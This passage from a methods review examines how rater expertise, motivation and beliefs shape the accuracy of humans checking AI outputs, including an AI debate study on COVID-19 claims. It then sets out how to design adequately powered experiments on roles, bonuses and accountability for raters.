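The experiment also does not show whether attitudes toward AI, which predicted accuracy, change the effect of a bonus. The researchers tested whether their three randomized changes altered each other's effects, but not whether the bonus worked differently for people who liked or disliked AI. A bonus with no average effect could still help one of these groups and harm the other. For example, it might encourage people who trust AI to check more, while making people who already doubt it reject even more correct values.

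### What specialists know and what they look for

Results from the emissions task show why expertise could change the effect of an incentive. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Only 21% gave the right answer on one correct value, which required knowledge of two ways of accounting for electricity.

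An accountant who knows these rules but is in a hurry might respond well to a bonus that does little for other participants. This is a prediction, since nobody offered the bonus to accountants.

Professional experience doesn't by itself ensure that people catch AI errors. The 12 experts in *EduPanel* saw AI scores for teaching videos, including 26 planted errors that differed from the AI's real score by at least two points on a five-point scale. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the roughly correct ones. They caught more of the planted scores that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%), and more of the four-point errors (55%) than the two-point errors (29%).

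The experts also rarely changed their own scores when they noticed that the AI's score was bad. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a score that was roughly right. It would therefore matter whether a developer rewarded the experts for flagging the AI's mistake or for their final score.

"Expert" meant someone with a degree and teaching experience, and the videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The experts were lay raters in biology when they judged one video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although the AI detected the mistake. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation.

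The study can't show how much the specialists' experience helped, because no lay raters checked the same planted errors. The researchers also removed planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, where specialists should have the largest advantage. The study didn't test any incentives.

Specialists and lay people also disagree about what to check. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. Each participant wrote criteria for judging AI answers, first after reading the request and again after seeing three answers to it.

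The experts drew on professional standards. For an answer about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily fibre and protein. Another said that weight-loss advice should not include specific diets such as the ketogenic diet. Lay users more often asked for plain language, clear headings and advice that fitted their budget. In mathematics, teachers wanted an answer to identify the student's exact mistake, while one lay user wanted a short introduction to ease the student into the topic.

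The researchers didn't test how accurately either group applied its criteria, but their interviews suggest that the two groups could respond differently to an instruction to check more carefully. A dietitian might look up the sugar content, while a lay user might reread the answer to see whether it is easy to follow. If the gold label depends on nutritional accuracy, only the dietitian's extra effort is likely to improve the score. A lay rater given a list of the dietitian's criteria might respond to the bonus more like a dietitian, at least when a number on a food label is enough to judge the answer.

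Choosing a reference answer is difficult because experts and lay users can judge the same outputs differently. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users for each field chose the better of two AI answers to 25 requests. GPT-4, acting as a separate judge, compared the same pairs of answers. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, while dietitians agreed 64% of the time and psychologists 60%.

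These figures measure agreement with the AI judge, not accuracy. A developer that used the judge's choices as gold labels would conclude that lay users were the better raters and might pay them larger bonuses. Dietitians would then earn less whenever they objected to something the judge missed. According to the study, the judge often missed harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts flagged.

### Volunteers and people who rate for money

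People's reasons for taking part could matter as much as their knowledge. Unlike paid online workers, volunteers don't risk losing money over bad work, but they may care more about the project, so messages about the value of the work could have less effect on them. Many online workers are also very experienced with such tasks. The surveyed participants in Beck and colleagues' study had typically completed more than 500 earlier tasks on Prolific, and might treat another appeal to be careful as routine.

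An accuracy bonus could raise or lower volunteers' accuracy. It might give them a reason to recheck an answer they would otherwise approve, or it might make volunteering feel like badly paid work. Beck and colleagues warn that motivation and performance may differ substantially among volunteers, student assistants, researchers and domain experts, but they tested only paid crowd workers.

Comparing existing volunteers with existing paid workers wouldn't settle the question. If volunteers for a medical project made fewer errors, the reason could be that they know more about medicine, have more free time or choose only the tasks they enjoy. Even an experiment on people in the relevant job may lack a comparison group. Le and Kunz, for example, recruited only retail employees for one of their scenarios.

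### Judges with different beliefs about COVID-19

One experiment tested whether two groups responded differently to an intervention, although the intervention was AI assistance rather than a role or incentive. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. These judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, such as one about how well cloth masks work. The researchers had gold labels based on scientific articles.

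Judges gave a first answer, exchanged messages with AI advisers over three rounds and then answered again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for an answer that was correct half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after.

| Judges' views | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead at the end |
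|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both improved by about 7 points after a debate. After a consultation, sceptical judges got better but mainstream judges got worse, which explains almost all of why debate seems to have helped mainstream judges much more.

When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of mainstream judges still gave the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. People who doubt the scientific consensus may also be more likely to doubt an AI adviser, which would fit Beck and colleagues' finding about negative attitudes to AI. But doubting official advice on COVID-19 and disliking automation are different attitudes, and the sceptical judges weren't more accurate before they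 received advice.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was significant for mainstream judges (p < .01) but not for sceptical ones (p = .2). As with the pilots and students, this doesn't establish that the groups differ. The researchers also compared the two effects directly, using odds (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). They estimated that debate's improvement in odds over consultancy was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptical ones. The margin of error ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = .13), which includes 1, the ratio that would mean both groups benefited equally.

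The judges completed almost 900 sessions, most lasting around 11 minutes, and debate's lead differed by more than 10 percentage points between mainstream and sceptical judges. But with 34 people in each group, the data are compatible with debate helping mainstream judges far more, and also with it helping sceptical judges slightly more.

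## How to test whether a role or incentive improves accuracy

A sound test of a title, a bonus or an audience changes only that factor and includes enough people to detect a useful gain in accuracy. Most experiments so far have not done both.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Randomly assigning raters to roles or incentives matters most, because raters who earn a title were probably more accurate already. All groups should also work over the same days, so that nobody mistakes improvement from practice for an effect of a bonus.

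The groups' instructions should be identical apart from the words under test. Suppose one group reads "You are an expert reviewer. Check every claim carefully" and the other reads nothing. Any improvement could come from the instruction to check carefully rather than from the title. A fairer comparison would tell both groups to check every claim carefully, but tell the first "You are an expert reviewer" and the second "You are one of our reviewers".

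Researchers then have to check whether raters noticed and believed what they read. After the last rating, they can ask each rater what their role was, whether they expected to have to explain their ratings, and how the bonus worked. Asking earlier might strengthen the effect by reminding raters of their role or incentive. Raters who answer incorrectly should stay in the main analysis, because people who forget their role may also skim the outputs, and excluding them could leave a more careful group.

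Researchers can create outputs that are known to be wrong by copying an answer that specialists have verified and changing one fact, such as the dose of a medicine. Specialists should then confirm that the altered claim is false. In each group, half of the raters see the original and half see the altered copy, so the correct and wrong outputs differ only in the error. The errors should resemble those that AI systems make.

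It also helps to fix the outputs in advance instead of letting raters talk to a live chatbot. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which participants correctly answered a question the chatbot had previously got wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot supported the right answer, so the participant had no error to catch.

Testers should report accuracy separately for correct and wrong outputs, because giving raters a title may make them stricter without making them better at telling the two apart. Results can differ widely between the two groups. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but 5.3 points and not statistically significant on those it had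 got wrong.

### Crossing role, accountability and pay

Someone who becomes a senior reviewer usually also gets a pay rise and has to defend decisions in meetings. An experiment can separate the effects of these changes by making three independent random choices for each rater: whether they get a senior title, whether they are told to expect questions about their decisions, and whether they can earn a bonus. This produces eight combinations, from none of the three to all three.

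With 224 people, each combination has 28. To measure the effect of the bonus, researchers compare the 112 people who could earn it with the 112 who couldn't. Half of each group has the title, and half of each group expects to explain their ratings, so neither factor can account for the difference. Researchers can use the same 224 people to test the effects of the title and accountability. Three separate experiments of this size would take 672 people.

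This comparison gives the average effect of the bonus across the other conditions. A developer who plans to offer only a bonus would want to know its effect on raters who have no title and don't expect questions. Only two of the eight combinations include such raters, so estimating that effect with the same precision would take four times as many people.

Offering a bonus for accuracy implies that someone will score the ratings, which is already a form of outcome accountability. To separate these effects, researchers can tell all raters that their ratings will be scored, and vary only whether the score affects pay and whether raters must explain their reasoning to a supervisor. They should also tell everyone the same thing about who will use the ratings. If researchers promise a conversation with a supervisor, it should take place, because online workers who catch researchers lying may not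 believe what they are told in the next study.

### How many ratings it takes

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. A guide from Wharton (2021) gives 80% as a common target. To detect a rise in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power at the usual .05 threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

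independent ratings. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. For the rise from 67.3% to 68.9% that accompanied DeepMind's bonus, *n* is about 13,300. For a rise of five points, it is about 1,320.

Ratings from one person aren't independent, because a careful rater tends to do well on all of them. If each person gives *m* ratings and any two of these have a correlation of *ρ*, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many ratings as it would if they were independent. With 28 ratings per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, it needs 2.35 times as many.

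| Rise from 67.3% | Independent ratings per group | Ratings per group at 28 each | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | 13,300 | 31,300 | 1,118 |
| 3 points | 3,740 | 8,800 | 314 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 3,100 | 111 |
| 10 points | 310 | 730 | 27 |

If the correlation were 0.10, detecting the five-point rise would take about 175 people per group instead of 111, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation is worthwhile. The calculation also ignores differences between outputs. If everyone rates the same 28 answers, the result may not hold for other answers, however many people take part.

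Jain and colleagues' raters completed 14.2 ratings an hour in the round that the bonus study repeated. At that pace, each group would need about 220 hours of work to detect a five-point rise and about 2,200 hours to detect a 1.6-point rise. DeepMind obtained an average of 185 hours per condition, and fewer than half of the sentences in that round were in the hard set.

Error detection is harder to measure than accuracy. If 15% of outputs are wrong, a rater who judges 28 sees only about four errors. The experiment with 111 people per group would have 80% power to detect only rises of roughly 10 points or more in the error detection rate, such as from 60% to 70%. Planting more errors would improve the measurement but make the test less like ordinary rating work.

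Researchers rarely have a good estimate of the effect size to expect, so many use a conventional one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) and *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), two studies of people working with AI, both assumed a "moderate" effect, which gave sample sizes of 244 and 230. In a two-group rating experiment like the one above, a moderate effect would be a rise of about 7 points, more than any bonus for checking AI outputs achieved overall. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes that statistical power in crowdsourcing experiments has had little formal study.

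### What a null result can tell us

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. DeepMind's comparison of unassisted raters was imprecise enough that a real five-point gain would have missed significance more than half the time.

Some researchers report that their studies had little power to detect small effects. Xu and colleagues also combined human and AI answers, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points over the AI alone. They estimated their power to detect an effect of that size at 5.4%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of people using AI at work, had 12 participants per condition, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.2 standard deviations, or a gain of about 16 points in the rating example.

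Recchia and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance to test whether people with a chatbot would be more accurate than the chatbot alone. They used the same sample to test the bonus, although its size had not been chosen for that purpose.

To show that a bonus does little, researchers need a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any gain worth paying for. With 111 people per group, the margin is about 3.5 points either way. If they measured no difference, a five-point gain would be implausible, but a two-point gain would still be possible.

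### Comparing effects between groups

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a bonus helps online workers more than specialists. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why this kind of comparison needs so many people. If half the sample is in each group, the effect in each group is estimated less precisely than the average effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their uncertainties. The margin of error on the difference is twice the margin on the average effect, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people.

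The difference between groups is also often smaller than the average effect. Take the experiment with 222 people, which can detect an average gain of five points:

- If the bonus adds 7.5 points for one group and 2.5 for the other, detecting the difference takes about 890 people.
- If it adds 6.25 and 3.75 points, detecting the difference takes about 3,550.

A study with the original 222 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting the smaller difference. Gelman shows that statistically significant results from such a study are, on average, more than three times as large as the true difference.

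The same arithmetic applies when testing whether one influence changes the effect of another. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if an original experiment had 100 participants, a follow-up testing whether a second factor reduces the effect by 70% needs 800 for the same power. A study that found a benefit from a bonus would therefore need a follow-up eight times as large to test whether the benefit is 70% smaller for raters who must explain their judgments. Data Colada also says that many published findings of this kind probably come from researchers dividing their participants in different ways until a result is significant. Registering the planned comparison in advance makes this harder.

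### How studies of AI advice pay people

Pay affects how hard participants try, so the results of an experiment depend on it even when the experiment isn't about incentives. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI, found in searches up to November 2023. Some of these studies also asked participants to assess the AI's recommendations, but most of the evidence is about people using advice.

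| What the study reported | Studies, of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| A purpose for the incentive, such as simulating high stakes | 36 |
| Possible effects of the incentive on the results | 12 |
| How researchers explained the pay to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

By these totals, 47 studies mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and 36 mentioned only base pay. The paper gives 41 for base pay only, which doesn't fit its other counts. Most researchers didn't explain why they chose the amounts they did. The few studies that tested the effect of varying pay used different tasks and reached different conclusions.

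Few studies describe how researchers explained the pay, which is a particular problem because a bonus can't motivate people who don't know how to earn it. One study's comprehension test included a question about the reward. In another, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn $2 for thorough work, then paid everyone.

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure with five steps:

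1. Decide what the incentive is for.
2. Set a fair base pay, using the minimum wage, the platform's advice, similar studies or a pilot.
3. Design any bonus, including its size, what it rewards and how performance translates into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

They also provide a public collection of schemes from earlier studies and a reporting template that covers the average and median pay participants actually received.

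Kaur and colleagues' examples show that the third step can conflict with a study's purpose. In one, people planned trips with AI advice and earned 20p per correct answer. The researchers considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, but decided against it because the study was meant to measure how much people relied on the AI of their own accord. They also considered higher base pay for harder trips, which they thought would make it easier to attribute a fall in accuracy to difficulty. But difficulty and pay would then change together, so nobody could separate their effects.

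The procedure would make studies easier to compare. Kaur and colleagues leave testing it to future work, so its effect on the reliability of results is unknown.

### Threats to the result

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find. In a study of AI errors, someone the instructions call a critic may reject more outputs to be helpful. Measuring error rates separately for correct and incorrect outputs would reveal this, but it would not reveal whether participants checked unusually hard for an hour because researchers were watching. Running the experiment over several sessions of ordinary rating work would reduce the problem and show whether the effect of the role or incentive fades.

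Selective dropout can make a role or incentive appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose 80 of every 100 raters are careful and right 72% of the time, and the other 20 are careless and right 52% of the time, for an average of 68%. If a hard-to-earn bonus makes all the careless raters drop out, the bonus group will average 72% even though no rater became more accurate.

Exclusions by the researchers can do the same. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a study that excluded 209 of its 551 participants, 143 from the one group without AI support and 66 from the three groups with it. The imbalance made recruitment so expensive that the researchers stopped assigning people fully at random. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* removed participants partly for how they responded to the AI's advice, which an intervention might change. Screening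 people before assigning them to groups is safer, as is reporting how many started and finished in each group.

Wrong gold labels usually make an effect look smaller. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true gain of five percentage points is measured as four, and detecting it takes over 50% more ratings. Errors that the labellers share with the raters are worse, because a rater who learns to recognize a common misconception is then marked wrong for it. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% when they all make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues discarded any sentence that one of their three labellers thought needed no assessment, which probably made the labels more reliable but left out some of the ambiguous cases that raters meet at work.

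Strictly speaking, the DeepMind bonus rewarded agreement with those trained labellers, whose ratings were a reasonable stand-in for the truth. A bonus for matching other participants can reward shared mistakes, and if the researchers also use the participants' majority view as the gold label, those mistakes will be scored as correct. Researchers can avoid this by paying the bonus for correct ratings of planted errors and verified correct answers, because the right rating then doesn't depend on what other participants think.
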